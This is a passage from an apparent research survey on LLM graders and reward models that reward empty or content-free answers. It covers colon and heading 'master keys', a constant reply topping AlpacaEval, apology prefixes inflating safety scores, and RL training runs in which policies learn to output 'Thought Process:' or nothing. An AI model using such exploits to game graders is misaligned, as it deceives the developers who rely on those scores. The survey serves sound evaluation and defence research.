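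The results on the three mathematics sets are more informative than the overall rates. Each entry in the table below gives the average rate for a one-word verdict, then the rate for step-by-step grading with a vote.

| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
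| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

If graders are solving the problems themselves, they should accept the strings most often on the easiest set and least often on the hardest. Only Qwen2.5-72B follows this pattern when graders give one-word verdicts, but all four graders, including the two LLaMA3 models, follow it when they write out their reasoning. Written reasoning also nearly removes the effect of the string's wording on GSM8K, where LLaMA3-70B accepts each of the ten strings between 96.1% and 97.0% of the time.

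For Qwen2.5-7B, we can roughly compare how often the model accepts empty answers with how often it solves the problems. Huang and colleagues report that its base version solves 88.2% of GSM8K, 64.6% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME. The step-by-step grader accepts empty answers on 87.6%, 51.6% and 4.2% of the corresponding sets. The models and problems aren't identical, so the near-perfect match on GSM8K is partly luck, but both series fall steeply from GSM8K to MATH to AIME. The one-word rates for this model (12.8%, 22.1% and 3.9%) don't resemble its solve rates.

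This suggests how reasoning can make the error worse. A request to think step by step is also the usual way to ask a model to solve a problem, and the prompt contains one, so the grader may solve it. If it writes a correct solution, its verdict then depends on that solution as well as the original prompt. The colon it was asked to grade is a single character far back in the text, while the solution it has just written ends in the same number as the reference answer. If the grader compares those two numbers, it will output YES. A grader that fails to solve the problem finds no such match, which would explain why reasoning helped LLaMA3-8B so much on AIME.

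A grader that solved the problem and attributed its own answer to the student would produce similar rates. It is less likely that graders are mainly copying the reference answer, because that would work just as well on AIME as on GSM8K. The graders' written reasoning should show whether they attributed an answer to the student or left the student out entirely, but the paper reports only the rates.

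A majority vote makes a grader's mistake less likely only if the grader makes it less than half the time. If each of five independent outputs has a 30% chance of being a mistaken YES, the majority is YES 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority is YES 84% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the five outputs are probably quite similar anyway. The experiment introduced the reasoning, the vote and the higher temperature together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

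Outside mathematics, the effect of reasoning is harder to explain. On the Multi-subject questions, reasoning lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 9.0% to 34.6%. OpenAI's o1 is also a clear counterexample to the idea that solving the problem leads a grader to overlook the response. It reasons before it answers and was good at competition mathematics for its time, yet it accepted only 0.4% of the empty answers on AIME.

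Huang and colleagues see a more general weakness in written reasoning, because a misleading response can steer the text a grader writes before its verdict. They point to the xVerify models, which give a verdict directly and accept almost none of the misleading responses. But xVerify's developers also trained it specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, which could be the reason. The LLaMA3 models also gave direct verdicts in the main experiment, and they had the highest false-positive rates.

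### Model size

Larger graders aren't reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested the ten strings on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The false positive rate was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The table shows these rates alongside two measures of ordinary grading ability and the rates Huang and colleagues found for single symbols when the grader didn't see the question.

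| Size of Qwen2.5 | Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench | FPR for master keys, question shown | FPR for symbols, question not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.10 | 55.15% | lowest | not tested |
| 1.5B | 0.83 | 83.95% | high | 3.4% |
| 3B | 0.81 | 88.35% | high | not tested |
| 7B | 0.85 | 89.05% | low (12.6%) | 8.3% |
| 14B | 0.92 | 92.40% | low | 0.9% |
| 32B | 0.90 | 93.25% | high | 2.1% |
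| 72B | 0.89 | 94.30% | high (66.8%) | 0.4% |

Zhao and colleagues propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that graders judge in four different ways depending on their size. They suggest the 0.5B model compares only the surface of the two texts and outputs NO at any obvious mismatch. The 1.5B and 3B models can detect a rough similarity in meaning, such as a shared unit or symbol, but can't check it carefully, so they output YES too easily. In this account, the 7B and 14B models compare precisely, while the 32B and 72B models solve the question themselves and overlook the response.

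Only the last stage has direct evidence, which comes from the question-removal test. The rates from Huang and colleagues are also consistent with it, because they don't rise at the largest sizes when the question is missing. The earlier stages are less convincing. The 0.5B model agrees with GPT-4o only slightly more often than chance, so its low false positive rate may just mean that it outputs NO to most things. Rough similarity is also an odd reason to accept a colon, which has no unit, symbol or meaning in common with 72. And in the tests without the question, the 1.5B model did better than the 7B model, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests.

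Self-solving also doesn't explain well why Alibaba's specialised mathematics models accept symbols much more often than ordinary models of the same size. The specialised models are better at solving problems, but Huang and colleagues didn't show them the questions. Training on many worked solutions may strengthen the association between text that looks mathematical and a correct answer, though neither research group tested this.

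### What the internal state has shown so far

Li, Wu and Liu compared the internal states that produce F before and after a string turned a NO into a YES, in three model families. The successful strings tended to shift the state in a few similar directions, which pointed away from NO and towards YES. Part of this is true by definition, since a string can only change the verdict by making F negative. The researchers call the finding descriptive and don't claim that it reveals a cause. It covers strings they already knew to be successful, and doesn't explain what in the string or the rest of the prompt shifted the state.

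Several studies from 2026 go further by tracing or changing graders' internal state, but they use ordinary answers rather than empty ones. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two stages. An evaluation first forms in the middle layers, spread over the words of the texts being compared. A separate group of components in the last layers then converts it into a rating. If graders process empty answers the same way, the mistake could arise in either stage.

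Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, replaced parts of the internal state in 41 graders while they were running. The replacements began to change the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict couldn't be read from the state until about 91%. They also trained small classifiers on the internal states of 50 graders, using a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The graders' own verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, and the classifiers' agreed 84.6% of the time. So a grader's internal state can contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect, and the state of a grader that accepts a colon might likewise contain the information that the answer is missing. But Mukherjee and Sitaram stress that a grader doesn't necessarily use the information a classifier can read from its state. The classifiers also had no advantage when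 graders scored one answer at a time, which is closer to the master-key setting.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the association explanation. Xu and colleagues added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a claim that most reviewers had liked or disliked them, and found directions in the grader's internal state that corresponded to these cues. Shifting the state along such a direction reproduced the biased score on a clean answer, and shifting it back restored the normal score on a biased one. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This shows that a surface cue can change a score through the internal state, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that this is how it normally happens.

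However, the cues that should have raised scores raised them only slightly. Across seven graders, they added an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points on a ten-point scale, while the negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points. An increase that small could change a close decision, but it seems unlikely to turn a clear NO into a YES.

The intervention that Mukherjee and Sitaram used would also work on empty answers. A researcher could give the same grader the same question twice, once with a colon as the answer and once with a wrong number, such as 65, and then copy the internal state from the wrong-number run into the colon run, one layer at a time. The layer and prompt position at which YES turned into NO would show where the grader starts to treat an empty answer differently from a wrong one.

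## The same failure where there is no reference answer: preference, quality and safety scores

Almost all the graders discussed so far had the correct answer in their prompts and only had to compare the response with it. Reward models trained on human preferences have no such answer, and often neither do graders that pick the better of two replies or rubric graders, which mark a response against a list of criteria.

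Errors are also harder to define without a reference answer, because a blank space that deserves a low score as an essay can deserve a high safety score as a reply to someone who wants help with a crime. In the studies published so far, bare symbols rarely outscore a response that does what was asked. The texts that do are mostly stock phrases that often accompany good responses, or texts produced by a search or a training run against the evaluator.

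### Every one-token answer, scored by ten reward models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is fixed, it is possible to score every one-token response, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Six have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and four of about 256,000, so one prompt produces roughly 1.8 million scores. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

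Since the prompt asks for one word, "love" is a real answer and deserves a high score. But the vocabularies also contain whitespace, emoji, word fragments and bits of code, most of which don't answer the question.

One model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest scores to words such as "LOVE" (4.6), "felicity" and "wonder". Its lowest scores, around −9.6, went mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes. A model with 3 billion parameters from the same developer scored "freedom" (3.4) above "love". Its lowest scores went mainly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse" (−11.4) and to long rows of asterisks or hash signs, so this model, at least, did not overrate meaningless symbols.

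Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to mark down the words themselves.

The closest this study comes to a master key is an answer that scores well on opposite questions. Most tokens that scored well as answers to what the best thing ever is scored badly as answers to what the worst thing is, but a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Longer replies that stressed how subjective the question is also scored well on both. Such replies are sensible for a question of taste, so their high scores are not clearly a mistake. They could still cause trouble in training, because a policy can give the same reply to many questions without engaging with any of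 them.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". How often a word occurs is no reason to prefer it as an answer, and they think the bias comes from the language models that reward models are built on.

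The ten models disagreed a good deal. To compare them with people, the researchers had them rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of all pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average between a reward model and the website's visitors was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Because the models differ this much, a test of one is a poor guide to the weak spots of another.

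A reward model that gives random gibberish low scores can still give high scores to gibberish found by optimisation. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), optimised gibberish averaged 43.8 on a top-ranked reward model, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random gibberish.

### One hotel review for a thousand translations

Machine translation researchers ran into a similar problem two years before the master-key paper. BLEURT is a learned metric that predicts how people would rate a translation. It compares the translation with a human-written reference, but it outputs a quality score instead of a verdict on whether the two match. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues used BLEURT and several other metrics as the reward for training translation models.

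Their method, minimum risk training, works much like the reinforcement learning described earlier, with up to twelve candidate translations per sentence. Formally, it minimises

R = Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y),

where P(ŷ | x) is the probability that the model translates the sentence x as ŷ, and Δ is a penalty that grows as the metric's score for ŷ against the reference y falls.

For English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU, an older metric that counts overlapping words, fell to zero. The model had learned to output a garbled German hotel review praising the location and helpful staff. It gave exactly the same text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386, together more than a third of the test set.

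BLEURT gave this review high scores whatever the reference was. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, the review scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the training data. The parallel texts used to train the translation model included many hotel reviews, so the model easily produced such sentences. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same kind of corpus, which may be why it overrated them so much. If that's right, related data had biased both the translation model and BLEURT towards hotel reviews, and the training run combined the two biases.

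A second metric, BARTScore, failed differently. In German-to-English translation, it gave high scores to the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. BARTScore rates a text by its probability under a language model, and repetition is easy to predict. Two other learned metrics, COMET and UniTE, caused no collapse of this kind, and neither did BLEURT when the target language was English. So the failure depended on the metric and the language pair, much as graders' false positive rates depend on the test set.

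### A constant reply at the top of three leaderboards

Graders that compare two chatbot replies have no reference answer either, and in 2023 and 2024 they scored the entries on some of the most popular public leaderboards. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" to three of these leaderboards. This is a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. The grader on all three was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

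| Benchmark | Questions | What the score means | Constant reply | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | win rate against an early GPT-4 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | average mark from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A win rate of 50% means that the grader rates a model's replies as equal to those of the comparison model. By this measure, the grader rated a constant reply, unrelated to any question, far above GPT-4 Turbo. If we count each AlpacaEval comparison as either won or lost, the constant reply won 84.0%, or about 676 of 805, whereas human judges would have given it almost none.

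AlpacaEval's length adjustment made the problem worse. It estimates what the win rate would be if length had no effect, to stop models from gaining by being wordy. The constant reply was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The reply won by exploiting the template into which the benchmark pastes the responses, not by being empty. When the researchers tried ordinary constant replies, such as "Pick me!" and paragraphs of praise for their own accuracy and clarity, GPT-4 Turbo gave them win rates of less than 1% on AlpacaEval. The graders in the master-key experiment did much worse when the response was a colon. Comparing each reply with a full answer from a strong model may have helped GPT-4 Turbo, because it makes an irrelevant reply easy to spot.

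All three benchmarks had seemed trustworthy on ordinary models. LMSYS (2024), the group behind MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto, compared each benchmark's ranking of 20 leading models with the ranking from human votes on its Chatbot Arena website. The rank correlations were 91.3% for MT-Bench, 90.8% for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 94.1% for Arena-Hard-Auto. None of those 20 models was designed to exploit the graders, so the comparison couldn't reveal the weakness.

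The maintainers' reactions are only partly documented. AlpacaEval's official results file still contains the entry, labelled "NullModel (adversarial)", and its 86.46% is the highest score in the file, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide to the benchmark by the software company Klu. Human readers can see the label, but a program that picks the top entry would still select a model that gives every prompt the same reply. Arena-Hard-Auto got a second version in 2025. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, an option to control for style, and newer graders, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. It is unclear whether the null-model result influenced these changes, and style control addresses a different problem. LMSYS had already published Arena-Hard-Auto as a stronger alternative to MT-Bench in April 2024, because MT-Bench could reliably tell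 apart only 22.6% of pairs of models, compared with 87.4% for the new benchmark.

### Apologies and safety scores

Unlike the null model, an apology needs no careful construction, and chatbots produce apologies all the time. Developers often use graders to decide which of two responses is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how far a fixed apology could change that decision.

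Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Various models answered them, and three people compared the responses in each of the resulting 2,303 pairs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then had eleven graders from five model families judge the responses with and without certain additions, such as the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In the paper's example, this sentence comes right before tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, so the response contains a refusal but still does everything the prompt asked.

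The researchers ran two tests. In the first, the grader compared a response with a copy that had the apology added at the start. The two are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. The researchers calculated a net win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the apologetic copy minus the share in which it chose the original. The second test is closer to normal use. The grader compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how many percentage points a model's win rate changed when all its responses began with the apology.

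| Grader | Net win rate of the apologetic copy | Shift in win rate between models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 12 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 5 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 point |
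| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The paper's headline figure, a shift in preferences of up to 98%, comes from GPT-4 Turbo in the first test. This is an extreme case, because the responses were nearly identical and gave the grader little else to judge by. When the responses really differed, the largest shift was 15 points. That is still large for a leaderboard, where neighbouring models are often a point or two apart. Repeating the same test moved the win rates by less than one point, so noise doesn't explain the shift. A developer could make a model look safer just by adding an apology to everything it writes.

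A grader's agreement with people did not predict its robustness. All eleven graders agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and larger models generally agreed more often, but the graders that agreed most often were not the most robust.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think that the graders rely on a correlation between apologies and safety in their training data. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, and a refusal is usually the safe response. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones begin with an apology. A grader that picks the response with the apology, and chooses at random when both or neither have one, would pick the safe response about 87% of the time without reading any further. Training on ordinary data would therefore do little to replace this shortcut with a better method.

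This resembles the association explanation for master keys, with the usual opening of a refusal in place of the usual opening of a solution.

The explanation is incomplete. The researchers chose two other additions for the same reason. A closing offer of further help, which often follows a refusal, moved no grader's win rate by more than 2 points. A fake source, chosen because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, lowered win rates by up to 8 points. So a phrase that goes with safe answers in the data doesn't automatically raise the score. The correlation also doesn't explain why apologies lower scores from Command R.

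A majority vote of three graders, chosen partly because they were biased in different directions, reduced the effect of the apology but did not remove it. An apology is also more likely to appear in training than the short phrases other researchers found by searching for text that raises quality scores across models, because the policy already writes apologies without encouragement.

### Phrases that imitate reflection

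A stock phrase can change which response a grader prefers even when the phrase appears in neither response. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as graders of paired responses. Some of these graders favoured whichever response came second. The table shows how often four of the graders chose the response that people preferred, averaged over four datasets.

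| Grader | Preferred response comes first | Preferred response comes second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 72.8% |

Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models treat earlier text as a first attempt and later text as the considered conclusion, because their training examples usually have that order. To test this, they placed the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The DeepSeek graders then favoured the second response even more. The phrase makes the second response look like the result of further thought, although it contains no information about either response. The researchers call this effect superficial reflection bias.

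The name does not fit all of Wang and colleagues' own results. DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, yet it had by far the strongest preference for the second response, and it also reacted to the phrase. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that the DeepSeek models share. That is plausible, but it means that the bias comes from the training data and not necessarily from reasoning before a verdict. It would also help to test a neutral phrase in the same place, because any interruption might draw attention to the text that follows it.

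*Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) treats the master-key effect as part of a wider tendency of graders to favor text that merely looks like reasoning, and groups it with other cases in which superficial features influence a grader's judgment.

The order of the options affected DeepSeek-R1's accuracy much less when the question had a definite answer. On mathematics questions with ten options, it was right 97% of the time normally and 96% of the time when the correct option came last. Solving a multiple-choice question leads the grader to the right choice because the solution matches one of the options. In the master-key experiments, by contrast, solving the problem seemed to lead some graders to overlook the response.

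Reasoning may also help graders judge preferences. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), graders compared responses from 1,000 RewardBench examples with their thinking mode on or off. With thinking on, their verdicts were more stable against all six biases tested, including length, order and irrelevant distractions. With thinking off, their verdicts stayed the same only about 74% of the time when length was added. The test did not include phrases that imitate reflection.

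## How a model in training learns to send empty answers

During training, a policy sometimes stops after a heading or writes nothing, by accident. If the grader accepts some of these answers, the training algorithm makes them more probable, and the grader then accepts more of them, which turns its error into reward hacking.

The idea is older than language-model graders. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues formally defined a reward as hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse at the true task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies this definition to training with a grader. Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The measured reward is p, but the true success rate is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up and the success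 rate falls from 45% to 42%. Researchers also call this over-optimisation, because further training keeps raising the score after quality has started to drop. The translation model that converged on a hotel review in 2023 is an early example.

### How a rare accident spreads

A simple model shows why the change can be slow at first and then sudden. Suppose that a policy does one of two things with every problem: it attempts a solution, or it writes "Thought process:" and stops. The grader rewards 30% of the attempts and 90% of the openers (both numbers are invented), so the opener has an advantage of Δ = 0.6. Let π be the probability that the policy writes the opener. If training simply follows the average reward uphill, the log-odds of the opener change at the rate

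d/dt log( π / (1 − π) ) = 2Δ · π(1 − π).

This rate is about 0.0012 when the policy writes the opener once in a thousand responses, and 0.3, or 250 times as high, when it writes the opener half the time. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, so a rare response is seldom rewarded at first, but each reward makes the policy more likely to write it again. GRPO probably shortens the slow phase because it gives extra weight to a success that is rare in its group.

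The opener spreads only if Δ is positive, meaning the grader accepts openers more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. An opener that works 90% of the time offers little gain to a policy that solves 85% of the problems, but a large one to a policy that solves 5%. Real policies can also attempt the easy problems and send the opener on the hard ones, so even a strong policy may benefit somewhat.

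Moya and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which a change that favours one response can also affect others. They find that two forces determine whether the wrong share q grows. One always raises q, and gets stronger as q rises, because more of the reward then goes to wrong responses. The other can raise or lower q. It raises q if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrong but accepted responses over correct ones. For instance, learning to begin with "Solution" could make full solutions more probable and the bare heading even more so. The analysis assumes that the grader stays the same during training and never rejects a correct response.

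### The run that collapsed

In the run that led to the master-key experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the policy and trained it on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each response with the reference answer. During training, the average response length fell sharply to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, there was a surge in the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

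After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:". Another 3% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were close variants, such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:". A few, such as "Let's solve the equation step by step.", were still faintly related to the question. Qwen2.5-72B marked about 90% of these responses as correct, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was very successful.

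The training method already included a common protection, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it was evidently too weak. The penalty for a response was 0.01 times the natural logarithm of how much more probable the response had become. If the starting model would have written the bare opener once in a million responses, the penalty for making it almost certain would be 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14, well below the average reward of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because the training also rescaled the rewards. A penalty several times larger might have stopped the policy from drifting, but it would also have held back useful changes.

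This was a single run that the researchers had not planned as an experiment. We can't tell from it how often such training collapses, or whether a grader that rejected openers would have prevented the collapse.

### The same training with two graders

In December 2025, Li and colleagues published a controlled comparison in *AdvJudge-Zero*, which NeurIPS 2026 later accepted. They trained the same small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with two versions of a Qwen3-30B grader. One was the ordinary model, and the other had been hardened by further training that included misleading strings and realistic wrong answers, labelled as wrong. In each run, the policy trained on 500 problems for 500 steps and wrote 16 responses per step, or 8,000 in total. The researchers did ten runs with each grader on MATH and ten with each on GSM8K.

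Counting false positives required a check that didn't depend on the grader. A response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or a number equal to it. This check is crude, because a wrong solution passes if the right number appears anywhere in it, but an empty response can't pass.

| | MATH, ordinary grader | MATH, hardened grader | GSM8K, ordinary grader | GSM8K, hardened grader |
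|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Rewarded responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The differences in false positives are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002 on MATH and 0.0006 on GSM8K). Both arms used the same policy, problems and training method, so the differences are good evidence that the grader's errors caused most of the false rewards.

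The policy found the exploits on its own. With the ordinary grader, 11,594 of the false positives (88%) were empty strings. The hardened grader rewarded only 74 empty strings, even though its extra training had not included empty responses. The policy also learned to write fragments of the text that normally sets up a chat, such as a sentence introducing a helpful assistant, but these were much rarer.

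Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed once it has 200 false positives, which is only 2.5% of its responses. By that definition, three GSM8K runs collapsed with the ordinary grader. Two of them had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of their rewarded responses were correct. The third had 5,629, and by the end its responses averaged zero words. Only this run resembles the original collapsed run. It also accounts for most of the GSM8K mean, which would be 114 without it, so the medians better describe a typical run.

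Hardened graders didn't always prevent very short or empty answers, either. On MATH, average response length ended below 30 words in two of the ten hardened runs, compared with five of the ten ordinary ones. On GSM8K, the hardened run with the same seed number as the worst ordinary run also ended at zero words, but it had only 68 false positives. If the two runs shared their random starting conditions, the policy may have been moving toward empty answers in both, and the ordinary grader then rewarded them. A policy that gives only empty answers may also have trouble recovering, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group of responses, and there are none when every response scores zero.

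Li and colleagues also ran smaller tests with other policies and graders. In three MATH runs with a stronger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary grader gave 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and on average 85% of the rewarded responses were correct. The stronger policy solved more problems and relied less on the grader's errors, as the simple model above predicts, but it still exploited some of them.

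When General-Verifier replaced Qwen3-30B as the grader, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were false positives. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the grader supplied one in its reasoning and then approved the response. Filling in missing answers this way is one possible explanation for master keys, and it can be enough to ruin a training run.

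The policy did not collapse, however, when Omni-Judge was the grader. Omni-Judge has known weaknesses, but it rejected the policy's empty responses and ordinary wrong answers, and the policy never produced the strings that the grader would have wrongly accepted.

### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained on a much larger scale. Their policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and each training step used 1,024 problems with eight responses per problem. A rule-based program checked every answer first, and a grader saw only the answers the program rejected. This arrangement keeps the program's high precision and lets the grader accept correct answers in unusual formats, but it also gives the grader a chance to accept a content-free answer such as a curly bracket.

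The researchers' graders included an unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after they trained it on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On ordinary responses that the program had rejected, the trained grader accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. A more accurate grader would be expected to produce a better policy. The table shows the best result from each run, which is an average over six mathematics benchmarks for the first two training sets and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for the third.

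| Grader used after the program | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The specially trained grader did worse than the untrained one, and on two of the three training sets it did worse than having no grader. On the science questions, the policy's best score was slightly below the starting model's 36.4.

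The DeepScaleR run showed no obvious problem for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply, and the policy's accuracy on the benchmarks later collapsed. The policy had learned to write either a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, both of which the grader accepted. By that point it had written roughly 3.7 million responses, and a test run of a few hundred thousand would not have revealed the grader's flaw. The reward began to diverge from actual correctness after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions.

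To tell real progress from false reward, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o accepts some master keys too, so its grades may have understated the gap between reward and real progress.

According to a proof by Moya and colleagues, some outside check of this kind is necessary. The proof considers a monitor that can see every prompt, response and reward in a training run but has no other information about which responses are correct. If the grader accepts a response, the record looks the same whether the response is right or wrong, so the monitor can't detect the error. Checking the correctness of some accepted responses helps, but more logging doesn't. For empty answers, the outside information that the proof excludes is easy to get, because anyone who reads the responses can see that "{" is not a solution.

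The untrained DeepSeek grader was vulnerable to single symbols in the separate test described earlier, but the policy didn't exploit this, and the grader gave the best result on DeepScaleR. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the vulnerability. They may be right, but the same policy found a similar one in R1-Distill-Verifier. The graders' different prompts might also explain the difference, or the run might have ended too soon.

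The results for General-Verifier conflict more sharply. It ruined all five of the runs by Li and colleagues but showed no sign of exploitation here. Several differences could explain this. The policy here was about fourteen times larger and could solve many more of the problems. The program had already rewarded most of the policy's correct answers, and the grader received only an extracted final answer instead of an unfinished solution that it might complete. No experiment has separated these possible causes, but the two results at least show that a grader's safety in training depends on the rest of the training setup.

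The researchers also trained with xVerify-3B, which had accepted almost no empty answers in their static test. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME was highest at the end of the run, at 21.7%.

### Low-content replies outside mathematics

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports an incident at Meta in which the exploit was long and complicated instead of empty. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its checker compares an agent's actions with a reference solution. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a grader judges free text, such as the wording of a message.

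When the researchers used an early version of the checker as the reward for training, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. The only action that counts in these tasks is the final message to the user, so the reward depended mostly on how the grader judged that message. The agent began to fill it with increasingly complex strings that resembled computer code. In one example, the agent had to find the person who shared the most calendar events with the user. The grader accepted a message that started normally and announced a result, but then continued with nested conditions and never gave a name.

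Froger and colleagues write that such strings overwhelmed the grader. They fixed the problem by adding a check on the message's style, which was the same for every task, and saw no exploitation in later experiments. They don't report how often the strings fooled the grader. The strings are also a less clear example of a master key than a colon is, because the code contained words related to the task, and its complexity may have mattered more than its lack of content.

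Graders of open-ended tasks often work from a rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how a policy responds to a weakness they deliberately added to this kind of grading. One grader scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as praise for itself. For comparison, they counted a task as completed if the rubric score was above 0.5. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were Qwen3.5-27B.

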